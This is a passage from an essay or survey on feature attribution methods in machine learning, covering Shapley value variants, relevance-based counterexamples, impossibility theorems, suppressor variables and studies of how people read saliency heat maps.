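Chen and colleagues reply to Kumar and colleagues that having two versions is not a flaw as long as people use each in its proper context. I find nothing in their experiments that contradicts this, but it makes whoever publishes the scores responsible for saying which version they used and which features they listed.

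Some objections apply to every version of Shapley values. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that each average 0, and for one input they equal 100 and 0.01. The output is 1, and each feature gets ½. Kumar and colleagues point out that the two features split the output equally whatever their values are, so the scores give no information about the features beyond the output.

They also doubt that people want credit divided at all. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings if it is kept at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, over either mutation. If absence counts as 0 and the beetle has both mutations, the Shapley values are ⅔ for the temperature and ⅙ for each mutation. This ranking matches people's preference, so the objection is weaker than it looks, but a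 reader can't tell from the numbers that the temperature was necessary and that neither mutation was.

Sundararajan and Najmi object that Shapley values can violate symmetry. Their example is the model $x_1 + x_2$, where each feature is either 1 or 2, and a case where both are 2. If $p$ is the share of the population with $x_1 = 2$ and $q$ is the share with $x_2 = 2$, the scores are $1 - p$ and $1 - q$, so two equal values in a symmetrical formula get different scores whenever $p$ and $q$ differ. Janzing and colleagues reply that the scores should differ, because the rarer value does more to explain why the output is above average. This reply works for someone who wants to know why the case is unusual, but someone who asks how the model weighs its inputs would expect equal scores.

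### Regrouping a feature

Even after choosing a version, a developer has to decide what counts as one feature. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how much this matters, using census data on 46,144 people in Virginia and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They replaced exact ages with age groups and compared how age ranked among each person's features before and after.

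Age's rank changed by as many as 20 places for some people. Where it had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. The data had eight original features, but the rankings were longer because the researchers had split each categorical feature into one yes-or-no column per category.

In these runs Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each grouping. A model that receives only broad age groups may rely on age less, so some of the lower scores could accurately describe a changed model. They therefore also kept the model fixed and regrouped the ages only for the explanation. When they divided ages into 12 equal ranges and used the median age in each, age fell from first place to fifth for one person. The scores then describe the model's response to a typical age in the group, but a reader would naturally take them to describe its response to the person's own age.

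A company could exploit this. Hwang and colleagues used a search algorithm to find age groups that made age look as unimportant as possible, while requiring the scores to add up to the original decision for at least as many people as with equal age ranges. With two groups, the scores did so for 88.6 per cent of people in the income data, so a careful auditor might notice the mismatches for the others. Race was easier to hide in a second data set, about public health insurance. Merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, and the scores still matched the decision for 98 per cent of people.

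Splitting a category into several columns has the same effect as copying a feature. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a medical model with separate columns for "smoker" and "non-smoker". Each column fully determines the other, so an explanation may give a high score to both or to only one. A reader who sees a low score for "non-smoker" could conclude that smoking hardly mattered. For race, Hwang and colleagues deal with this by adding up the scores of all the columns.

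### What each score can tell a reader

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tests eight versions of the Shapley value with fraud analysts and classifies them by what replaces an absent feature. The table below extends that classification to the other scores and adds the mistake a reader can easily make with each.

| Notion of importance | Question it answers | Misreading it invites |
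|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change when this input changes slightly? | A large change will have a proportionally large effect. |
| Removal effect | How does the output change if we replace this input and keep the rest? | An input with no effect played no part, even if another could substitute for it. |
| Baseline Shapley value | What is this input's share of the gap between this output and the output for one reference case? | A score of zero means that the model ignores the feature, when its value may only match the reference. |
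| Marginal Shapley value | What is this input's share of the gap from the average output, if we can set each input separately? | Changing the feature in real life would have this effect, or a group with a score of zero gets equal treatment. |
| Conditional Shapley value | How much does knowing this feature help to predict the output? | The model uses the feature. |
| Causal Shapley value | How much does setting this feature in the world change the output, including through other features? | The model reads the feature directly. |
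| Asymmetric Shapley value | How much does this feature reveal about the output beyond what its causes already reveal? | A feature with a low score has little weight in the model's calculation. |

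## Proofs that correct scores can fail to answer a reader's question

A careful reader could avoid every misreading in the table above by finding out which score they have and keeping to what it measures. Other problems are harder to avoid. Researchers have built models in which the feature that decides the output has a Shapley value of exactly zero. They have also proved that scores can't reliably answer some questions about a model, however well people read the scores.

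A feature attribution can mislead its reader in three ways. The score is wrong if it doesn't match its own definition. If the score is correct but the reader needs a different fact about the model, they have the wrong question for that score, and someone has to compute something else. The reading is wrong if the reader draws a conclusion the score doesn't support, which a better label might prevent.

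### Features that fix the output

João Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their colleagues judge importance by logic instead of averages. Take one input $v$. A set of features $S$ fixes the output if the output stays the same whatever happens to the other features:

$$f(x) = f(v) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ with } x_S = v_S$$

A set of features that fixes the output is minimal if dropping any feature from it leaves a set that no longer does. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

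When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, both features are relevant to $x_1$ AND $x_2$ because the output is fixed only by the two together. Both are also relevant to $x_1$ OR $x_2$ because each fixes the output alone. But when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the OR model returns 1 because of $x_1$, and $x_2$ is irrelevant.

Relevance also matters to people who want a different output. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose change can alter the output. Someone who only wants the output to change therefore never needs to change an irrelevant feature.

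### A deciding feature with a score of zero

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1:

$$f(1,0) = f(1,1) = 1, \qquad f(0,1) = 2, \qquad f(0,0) = -2$$

All four inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent and the marginal and conditional versions of the Shapley value agree. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Setting $x_1 = 1$ fixes that output, and $x_2$ is irrelevant. To get the Shapley values, we need the average output for each set of known features.

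| Features present | Outputs averaged | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 2, −2 | ½ |
| $x_1$ | 1, 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 2, 1 | 1½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Adding $x_1$ first raises the average from ½ to 1, and adding it second lowers the average from 1½ to 1. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the mean of these two changes, +½ and −½, which is 0. Adding $x_2$ first raises the average from ½ to 1½, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is ½. The Shapley values therefore give all the credit to $x_2$, which is irrelevant, and none to $x_1$, which determines the output.

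The example is one of a family in which $f(0,1) = 1 + 2\alpha$ and $f(0,0) = 1 - 6\alpha$, for any number $\alpha$ other than 0. At (1, 1), $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 100$, the irrelevant feature $x_2$ scores 100, although the output is still 1 and $x_2$ still has no effect on it while $x_1 = 1$. Marques-Silva and colleagues trace the problem to the averages, because outputs for inputs with $x_1 = 0$ can shift the scores for (1, 1) by any amount.

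These values are exact, so better software would not help. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) distinguishes such results from most earlier criticism of SHAP, which it says concerns problems with the existing tools and not necessarily with the theory. The conflict also doesn't require a model with odd numerical outputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features, it can arise in models that return only 0 or 1. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe a continuous model whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. The deciding feature again scores 0 and the irrelevant one doesn't.

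Huang and Marques-Silva also looked for conflicts in models that other people had published. In a decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, at least one irrelevant feature had a score larger in absolute value than that of a relevant feature for 151 of the 768 possible patients. In a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe, this happened for 82 of the 486 possible inputs. In decision diagrams that they built from five public datasets, it happened in 11.5 to 33.3 per cent of the cases they checked.

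One patient in the meningitis tree is over five years old, lives in a rural area, isn't vomiting and has no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). Age and the rural area are together enough to determine the tree's answer, and so are age and the absence of vomiting. Petechiae are irrelevant, and their presence would not have changed the answer. Yet their absence scores −0.143, while the rural area and the absence of vomiting score 0.045 each. A doctor who checked the features in order of absolute score would look for petechiae right after age.

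It is less clear how often this matters in practice. The 768 patients are all possible combinations of symptoms, counted equally, but some combinations are more common than others among real patients. The figures also count conflicts between two tiny scores at the bottom of the list, where few people would look.

### Whether the zero is a mistake

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that 0 and ½ are correct averages over inputs the reader doesn't have. The scores add up to ½, as they should, because the output is 1 and the average output is ½. The score for $x_1$ is zero because $x_1$ raises the average in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other.

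Although $x_2$ is irrelevant at (1, 1), it determines whether the output is 2 or −2 when $x_1$ is 0. Suppose someone at (1, 1) wants a lower output. Changing $x_1$ alone raises it to 2, and only changing both features lowers it. Relevance depends only on whether the output changes, not on the direction, so an irrelevant feature can still be necessary for lowering the output.

Huang and Marques-Silva consider the objection that relevance and Shapley values are simply different measures. They answer that they can't see how the scores could be interpreted in a way that wouldn't mislead people. They also quote Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, early advocates of Shapley values for explaining models, who wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

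That principle is true in a narrow sense. A feature gets 0 if adding it to any set $S$ leaves $v(S)$ unchanged, and $x_2$ changes $v(S)$ when it is added first. But "no influence on the prediction" sounds like a statement about this particular prediction. A reader who took it that way would conclude from the score of ½ that $x_2$ had influenced the output at (1, 1).

Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik offer another defence in recent work that Létoffé and colleagues quote. They acknowledge the criticism but point to SHAP's wide use and its part in discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour. A record of discoveries is some evidence that high scores often point to useful features, but it doesn't help a reader recognize the cases where they don't.

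I think the averaging reply shows that the scores are computed correctly but leaves their usefulness in doubt. People often describe a Shapley value as explaining why this output differs from the average one. Here the average is ½ and the output is 1. Learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output to 1, while learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises it to 1½. The Shapley values nevertheless give $x_2$ all the credit, and it is hard to say who would want that answer. The scores are correct by their own definition, but they don't tell a reader what settled this output, and anyone who takes the 0 for $x_1$ to mean "no effect" has misread it.

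Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading when it conflicts with relevance. The counterexamples therefore prove that two definitions of importance conflict. Unless people read the scores as statements about relevance, the counterexamples don't show that anyone is misled.

### Scores built on relevance

The same researchers want to keep Shapley values but replace the payoff $v(S)$, because they blame the way it averages outputs. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describes an early compromise that keeps the averaging but first recodes the outputs, counting 1 for any input with the same output as $v$ and 0 for any other. In the example, this gives ½ to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. But for a model that returns only 0 or 1, recoding at most swaps the two values, so the conflicts in such models remain.

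The full repair drops the averages:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ fixes the output} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature now gets credit only when adding it to a set that doesn't fix the output makes the set fix it. An irrelevant feature never does this, so it always scores 0, and every relevant feature scores more than 0. In the example, $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0.

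This removes the conflict with relevance, but the scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they no longer show the direction or size of an effect. The table compares the two kinds of score on some small models where every feature is 0 or 1 and all inputs are equally likely.

| Model and input | Shapley values | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| The example at (1, 1) | 0 and ½ | 1 and 0 |
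| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ at (1, 0) | ⅜ and −⅛ | 1 and 0 |
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ at (1, 1) | ⅛ and ⅛ | ½ and ½ |
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ at (1, 1) | ⅜ and ⅜ | ½ and ½ |
| $100x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1) | 50 and ½ | ½ and ½ |

In the last row the output is 101. Changing $x_1$ lowers it by 100 and changing $x_2$ lowers it by 1, but both features must be fixed to keep the output at exactly 101, so they get equal scores. A reader could easily conclude that they matter equally. Marques-Silva and colleagues allow for this by letting the user decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same. If a difference of 1 is too small to matter, fixing $x_1$ alone is enough, and the scores become 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The reader then needs to know the tolerance, much as the reader of an ordinary Shapley value needs to know the background.

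Proving that a set of features fixes the output of a large neural network requires ruling out every possible exception, which is seldom feasible. Marques-Silva and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, therefore checks only a sample of inputs. It treats a set of features as fixing the output if every sampled input that shares those feature values with the case being explained also has the same output. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting explanations are accurate for the sample but may not be accurate for the model.

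The method can fail when the sample is small. If nobody else in the sample has this person's exact income, income alone counts as fixing the output, because there is no one with the same income to show a different output. As with conditional Shapley values, if each of the person's values is unique, all the features get the same score unless near matches are allowed.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and covers the top five features, with most weight on the top three. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on measurements of iris flowers to 0.0 on images of handwritten digits, and was below 0.25 on six datasets. They conclude that the two tools are essentially uncorrelated, but the iris result doesn't support that. They also treat the disagreement as evidence against SHAP. It is evidence that the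 tools measure different things, and it counts against SHAP only if one already accepts relevance as the standard. Marques-Silva called nuSHAP "still a prototype" in a 2026 talk.

### The same scores for opposite behaviour

A refused borrower is less likely to ask which features fixed the decision than to ask what would happen if one of them changed. The earlier examples of Shapley values with misleading signs left open whether a more skilful reader could have worked out the answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that for many methods no amount of skill is enough. Their theorem needs four conditions:

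- The scores are complete, which means that they add up to the gap between this output and a reference, such as the average output over the background.
- The scores are linear. What the proof needs is that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The model could be any of a fairly rich class, which includes functions made of several straight pieces. Neural networks easily qualify.
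- The background includes values outside the range of changes that the reader is asking about.

Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The proof relies on completeness, which makes a score depend on the model's behaviour everywhere in the background, while the reader is asking about behaviour near one input. One can therefore hold the behaviour near the input constant and adjust the rest of the model until the score takes any chosen value.

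Three models with a single feature each show that correct scores can fail to answer a reader's question. The background values 1 to 5 are equally likely, and the person has $x = 3$. Each model interpolates linearly between its listed outputs.

| | $x=1$ | $x=2$ | $x=3$ | $x=4$ | $x=5$ | Average | Score at $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 3 | +2 |
| Model B | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | +2 |
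| Model C | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 7 | −2 |

With only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the model's output minus the average output. Raising $x$ from 3 to 4 raises model A's output and lowers model B's, but the feature's score is +2 in both. Models A and C behave identically for $x$ between 2 and 4, but their scores have opposite signs.

Suppose a reader has some rule for turning scores into predictions, and on seeing +2 the rule predicts "the output will rise" with probability $p$. The rule is right about model A with probability $p$ and about model B with probability $1 - p$. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if the reader guessed by flipping a coin. In general, the rule's lowest success rate over all models whose output rises and its lowest success rate over all models whose output doesn't can't add up to more than 1.

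Seeing more scores doesn't help. If we add the same functions of other features to models A and B, linearity means that this doesn't change the score for $x$ and that the other features get identical scores in both models. The outputs and averages also match, so the reader has no way to tell the models apart.

The scores in the table are correct, and the problem identified by the theorem is the question readers use them to answer, not how they read them. A warning label can therefore discourage people from inferring directions from the scores, but it can't help them do so correctly. The corrected scores of Marques-Silva and colleagues aren't complete in this sense, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They fail here for the simpler reason that when a model has only one feature, that feature always scores 1, so all three models look the same.

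The theorem concerns the worst models in a class and doesn't establish how often trained networks behave like models A and B. A reader who knows more about the model can infer more from the scores. For example, a reader who knows that the model is linear in $x$, and who knows $x$ and its background average, can recover the slope from the Shapley value unless $x$ equals that average. Gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and they give the right direction for a sufficiently small change.

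When the scores can't answer a reader's question, the simplest solution is to run the model again. At $x = 4$, model A returns 6 and model B returns 4, so one extra run is enough here. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which they say can outperform more complex attribution methods. This takes more runs when people want to change many features at once, or when the output may rise and fall between the values they test.

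### Useful to the model, unrelated to the target

Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and their colleagues study a different conflict, in which a feature is useful to a model but statistically unrelated to the target, the quantity the model is meant to predict. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts a feature as important only if it has a statistical dependence on the target. A suppressor variable has none, but it still helps the model remove noise from another feature.

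Let a signal $s$ and some noise $n$ be independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The target is $s$, but the data contain only

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the target perfectly. Without $x_2$, the best model would be right only 75 per cent of the time, because $x_1$ is 0 half the time and the signal could then be +1 or −1. Yet $x_2$ is useless on its own, since the signal is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever $x_2$ is. This makes $x_2$ a suppressor, like the breakfast in Martin and Haufe's diabetes example.

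Both features average 0, so the marginal Shapley values are $x_1$ and $-x_2$. The table gives the scores for the two cases where the target is 1.

| Signal and noise | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Output | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 1 | 2 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 and −1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

In the second row, the marginal scores give all the credit to the suppressor and none to the only feature associated with the target. Even the conditional scores give the suppressor half the credit. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows by calculation that several attribution methods give suppressors non-zero scores when features are correlated, and warns that keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't usually solve the problem. With the marginal scores in the second row, doing so would keep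 the suppressor and drop the feature associated with the target.

A score of 0 for $x_2$ would be false as a statement about the model, although the 2021 definition treats any other score as wrong. If a clerk enters $x_2$ as 1 instead of −1, the output falls from 1 to −1, and someone checking the model for errors needs to know that. The scores are better described as correct answers to a question about the model, but they are the wrong scores for a scientist looking for signs of a disease, whose question is about patients. Readers can also misinterpret the scores. *Theoretical Behavior* cites an earlier argument that people who learn that a feature is "important" often assume it is associated with the target.

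The assumption can lead to bad decisions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that advice on how to get a different prediction may include changing a suppressor, which cannot affect the real target. It also notes that a model may use a sensitive attribute only to remove variation related to it from other features. Suppose a blood test has different normal ranges for men and women. A model that uses sex to adjust the reading might give sex a high score even if men and women were equally likely to have the disease. An auditor who took the score as a sign of bias might have sex removed from the model's inputs, and the model would then misjudge readings for both men and women.

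The same paper argues that methods which score suppressors can't identify confounding. A confounder is a hidden cause of both a feature and the target, and it can lead a model to learn a shortcut that fails on new data. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions can tell such shortcuts from harmless features. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each, under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each. In the third, the training photographs had no watermark.

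The networks in the first condition learned the shortcut. Their AUROC (the chance that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat) was 0.92 on photographs similar to the training set, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The AUROC of the networks trained with balanced watermarks was about 0.89 on every test set.

The watermark should have scored much higher in the networks that relied on it to identify dogs, but this reliance had little effect on its score. For five attribution methods, Clark and colleagues took the ratio of the watermarked area's average importance to that of the whole image. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been a clue to the animal during training explained at most 3 per cent. The heat maps resembled the output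 of an edge detector, and the watermark scored much lower when the researchers coded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones.

Suppression can't explain all of this, because the watermark also stood out for networks trained without watermarks. An unfamiliar mark could disturb such a network, so some of the importance may be real. But the scores depend so little on what the network learned, and so much on how the pixels are coded, that there is a serious possibility they are wrong, at least as an account of what it learned.

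The result also weakens a well-known example of successful attribution. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues reported using a heat map to discover that a classifier relied on a photographer's watermark to recognize horses. Clark and colleagues used the same attribution method with the same settings, and it highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it as a clue. The classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but the heat map alone was not good evidence that it did.

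## Whether readers see the importance that a heat map shows

The misreadings described so far concern what the scores mean, but readers may also misperceive the scores themselves. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) uses the psychologist Denis Hilton's distinction between finding the causes of an event and presenting them to someone. An explainer can find the right causes and still present them badly, for example in a poor display. Suppose a heat map gives a long word and a short word the same score and the same shade of red. If readers see the long word as more important, the heat map has misled them about the scores before they draw any conclusion about the model.

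### Rating words with random scores

Schuff and colleagues looked for distortions of this kind. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and told them the study was about a model that judges the sentiment of reviews. Each participant saw 150 short sentences, such as "Great Service, Thanks Don", with the words shaded in red according to their scores. The participant rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). This produced 7,500 ratings.

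The researchers drew the scores shown as colours at random, separately for each participant, instead of taking them from a model. They wanted to cover all shades evenly and to study how people read scores in general.

Random scores also separate the effect of a word's colour from the effect of the word itself. A real sentiment model would probably give "wonderful" a high score and "of" a low one, so if people rated "wonderful" higher, either the colour or the word could be the reason. With random scores, "of" is dark red as often as "wonderful" is, so any consistent difference between their ratings must come from something other than colour.

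To measure these other influences, the researchers fitted a statistical model that adds up a separate curve for each one. In simplified form:

$$\eta = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + a_p + b_p \times \text{colour}$$

Here $\eta$ is the perceived importance of the word on a hidden continuous scale. The term $a_p$ is participant $p$'s general tendency to give high or low ratings, and $b_p$ is how strongly that person responds to colour. Cut-offs turn $\eta$ into a rating. In this study, values between 3.29 and 5.15 give a 4 and values between 5.15 and 7.1 give a 5, so one point on the rating scale is about two units of $\eta$. The fitting procedure flattens any curve that the data don't support. If people responded only to colour, every curve except $f_1$ would be flat.

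If people are reading only the colour, two words with the same shade should get the same average rating, whatever else differs between them. Nobody can say whether a medium red should be a 4 or a 5, but the method doesn't require a correct rating.

### What changed the ratings besides colour

Colour had by far the largest effect, and people rated darker words higher over almost the whole range, so they were clearly reading the heat map. But five other influences were also statistically significant, and some are stronger evidence of misreading than others.

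Of the influences on readers' importance ratings, word length is the hardest to justify. At the same shade, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. The font gave every letter the same width, so an eight-letter word had a coloured box four times as wide as a two-letter word's. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people respond to the amount of red as well as its shade, but this doesn't explain why ratings fell for very long words.

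Two other effects suggest that people compare colours within a sentence. A word got a lower rating if more of the other words were darker, and if it was in a longer sentence, where people see a wider range of shades. One participant gave a light pink "Best" a 2 because the other words had deeper colours. Comparing colours distorts the reading only if each shade has a fixed meaning. Attribution scores often have no natural maximum, so a developer has to decide which score gets the darkest red. Someone who wants to know which words mattered most in a sentence has to compare them anyway.

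Readers also gave strongly positive and strongly negative words higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. Schuff and colleagues interpret this as substitution, where people partly replace the hard question of what mattered to the model with the easier one of what would matter to them. Such substitution is a mild form of the social attribution that Jacovi and Goldberg described.

The participants' comments suggest that some saw the colour correctly but disagreed with it. One person gave a red full stop a 3, after wondering why it would be important, "even though the AI coded it as red color". That may be reasonable, since a faulty explanation is more likely than a sentiment model that depends heavily on a full stop. *See What I Mean?* (2025) separates perceiving an explanation from comprehending and interpreting it, and a rating from 1 to 7 combines all three. The sentiment effect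 shows that people's beliefs about the model depend on more than the heat map, but not that they misread it.

Ratings also rose over the course of the experiment and were still rising at the 150th sentence. The researchers suggest that people rated cautiously at first to leave room for stronger colours later. If so, people changed how they used the rating scale. Someone who gives the same shade a 4 at the start and a 5 an hour later may have the same idea of the model both times.

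Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) found little cause for concern in a larger study of a different order effect, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*. They asked 713 people to check boxes that a fictitious model had supposedly drawn around faces in blurred photographs. In one of their two experiments, the boxes were right 60 per cent of the time for everyone, but some people saw most of the errors early and others late. The order had a small effect on how closely people followed the model's boxes and none on how accurate or trustworthy they thought it was. The experiment didn't test whether people's ratings of the same colour drift over time, but it suggests that seeing errors early need not distort later judgements.

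The comments also showed that some participants treated very pale colours as no colour at all. One gave a faintly shaded symbol a 1, saying it had no colour code. In a heat map, a small score can therefore look the same as a score of zero.

These results don't show how often the distortions would change a reader's conclusions. A statistically significant effect may be too small to make a pale word seem more important than a dark one, and Schuff and colleagues didn't count how often that happened. Participants also differed greatly in how high they rated words overall and in how strongly colour changed their ratings. Some of that variation surely comes from how they used the scale.

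### German sentences and real scores

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings. The sentences were in German, and the supposed model checked facts instead of judging sentiment. The effects of word length, sentence length and order of presentation appeared again, but ratings levelled off about halfway through. The effect of word length levelled off at around 15 letters instead of reversing after eight, perhaps because German words are longer. A word's rank within its sentence no longer had a significant effect.

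Capital letters and grammar now also affected the ratings. By a rough conversion of the published estimates into points on the rating scale, a capital first letter, which every German noun has, added about a quarter of a point. Expressions of time such as "today" were rated about one point higher than punctuation marks of the same colour. This difference is probably somewhat exaggerated, because it was the largest of 33 estimates for grammatical roles. It still fits the idea that people project their own judgement onto the model, since a person checking a factual claim would look at dates and numbers.

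The third experiment replaced the random scores with integrated gradients from a real sentiment model. Sixty new participants gave 9,000 ratings of English review sentences, about 3,000 of them for ordinary heat maps and the rest for two other kinds of display. Word length and rank significantly affected the ratings of ordinary heat maps, and so did how common the word was, which hadn't before. Sentence length, sentiment and order of presentation did not significantly affect them.

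These missing effects are weak evidence that the distortions disappear with real scores. The experiment collected fewer than half as many ratings as the main study, and each participant saw only 50 sentences in the ordinary display, which leaves less time for ratings to drift. The effect of sentiment came close to significance ($p = 0.06$), and it is harder to isolate here because a sentiment model probably already gives emotional words darker colours.

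### Neighbouring words

Heat maps score each word separately, but people read in phrases, so if "New" is dark red and "York" is pale, a reader may think "York" mattered more than its colour shows. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, using 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a model that supposedly judged whether each was factual. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw Shapley values, computed for a real language model with the SHAP package.

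They added four curves to the statistical model, one each for left and right neighbours that did or didn't form a phrase with the rated word. Two words counted as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often.

With random scores, readers rated a word closer to the importance of its left neighbour when both were in the same phrase, as in the "New York" example, but only if the rated word had a medium shade. Psychologists call this assimilation. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, called contrast, so a word looked less important next to a darker one. A right neighbour in the same phrase had no significant effect.

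With Shapley values, only a right neighbour in the same phrase had a significant effect. It produced assimilation when the rated word was pale and contrast when its colour was medium. Neighbours therefore mattered in both experiments, but not the same ones. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that this is because the Shapley values of adjacent words depend on each other. Alternatively, the effects may be too weak to measure reliably. Two of the three significant results with random scores had $p$-values of 0.038 and 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Jacovi and colleagues describe the study as only a "proof of existence" for one plausible setting.

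Assimilation may also help readers understand the model. If the model responds to "New York" as a unit, the division of credit between the two words means little. A reader who mentally shares the credit between them may be closer to the truth than one who takes each colour literally, despite having misread the map's scores.

The study also retested the earlier influences. The table shows which ones were statistically significant in the five experiments, for ordinary heat maps only. A dash means the researchers reported no result.

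| Influence on the rating | Reviews, random scores | German, random scores | Reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random scores | Wikipedia, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order of presentation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
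| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sentiment | Yes | – | No | – | – |

Jacovi and colleagues write that they reproduced the effect of capital letters with both kinds of score, but their test for Shapley values gives $p = 0.71$. Word length is the only influence that was significant every time, across two languages, two supposed tasks and three sources of scores. The evidence for the other influences depends much more on the setting. Largely the same group of researchers ran all five experiments, using the same rating task, so an independent replication with a different task would add more than another experiment of the same kind.

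### When the reader already expects an answer

A participant's refusal to take the full stop seriously illustrates belief bias, the tendency to judge a claim by how believable it is instead of by the evidence or logic behind it. In a standard example, people are told that all birds are animals and that no animals can fly, and have to judge whether it follows that no birds can fly. They reject this argument more often than the same one about cats, although both are valid.

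González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, studied how belief bias affects people who use attributions. They asked 123 people to predict which words in a passage a question-answering model would choose as its answer. One of the two models answered about 75 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers had trained the other to choose the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared, which no person would do. Some participants saw the ten words with the highest attribution scores highlighted, and others saw no highlighting. Everyone saw the model's real answer after each prediction, so they could learn how it behaved.

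| What participants saw | Predicted the good model's answer | Predicted the odd model's answer | Gave the correct answer for the odd model's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 45% | 16% | 48% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% | 22% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% | 6% |

Without highlighting, people tended to choose the correct answer even though they were supposed to predict the odd model's answer. They relied on their own beliefs and never worked out the model's simple rule. With highlighting, they mostly predicted the model's answer. This result is more encouraging for attributions than the rating experiments, because it shows that readers can take in information that contradicts what they expect. But part of the improvement may come from copying, since the highlighted words can include the answer, and a participant who picked from them would do well without learning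 why the model chose it.

Belief bias can also mislead researchers. Someone who tested only the good model would conclude that integrated gradients communicate better than plain gradients, but the order was reversed for the odd model. In a second experiment, 48 people compared highlights from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better. They chose the good model over the odd one 95 per cent of the time with integrated gradients and 89 per cent with plain gradients. When the good model was paired with an ordinary but weaker one, the figures were 52 and 85 per cent.

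González and colleagues explain the drop to 52 per cent, barely above chance, by the loss of a shortcut. People can reject the odd model by comparing its highlights with their own reasons, because the highlights look absurd to anyone. When both models behave sensibly, people have to use the details of the attribution. Half the comments on integrated gradients in this condition were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant. The researchers note that the model may still have used those words, in which case an engineer might have learned more from them than these participants did.

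### Bar charts and corrected colours

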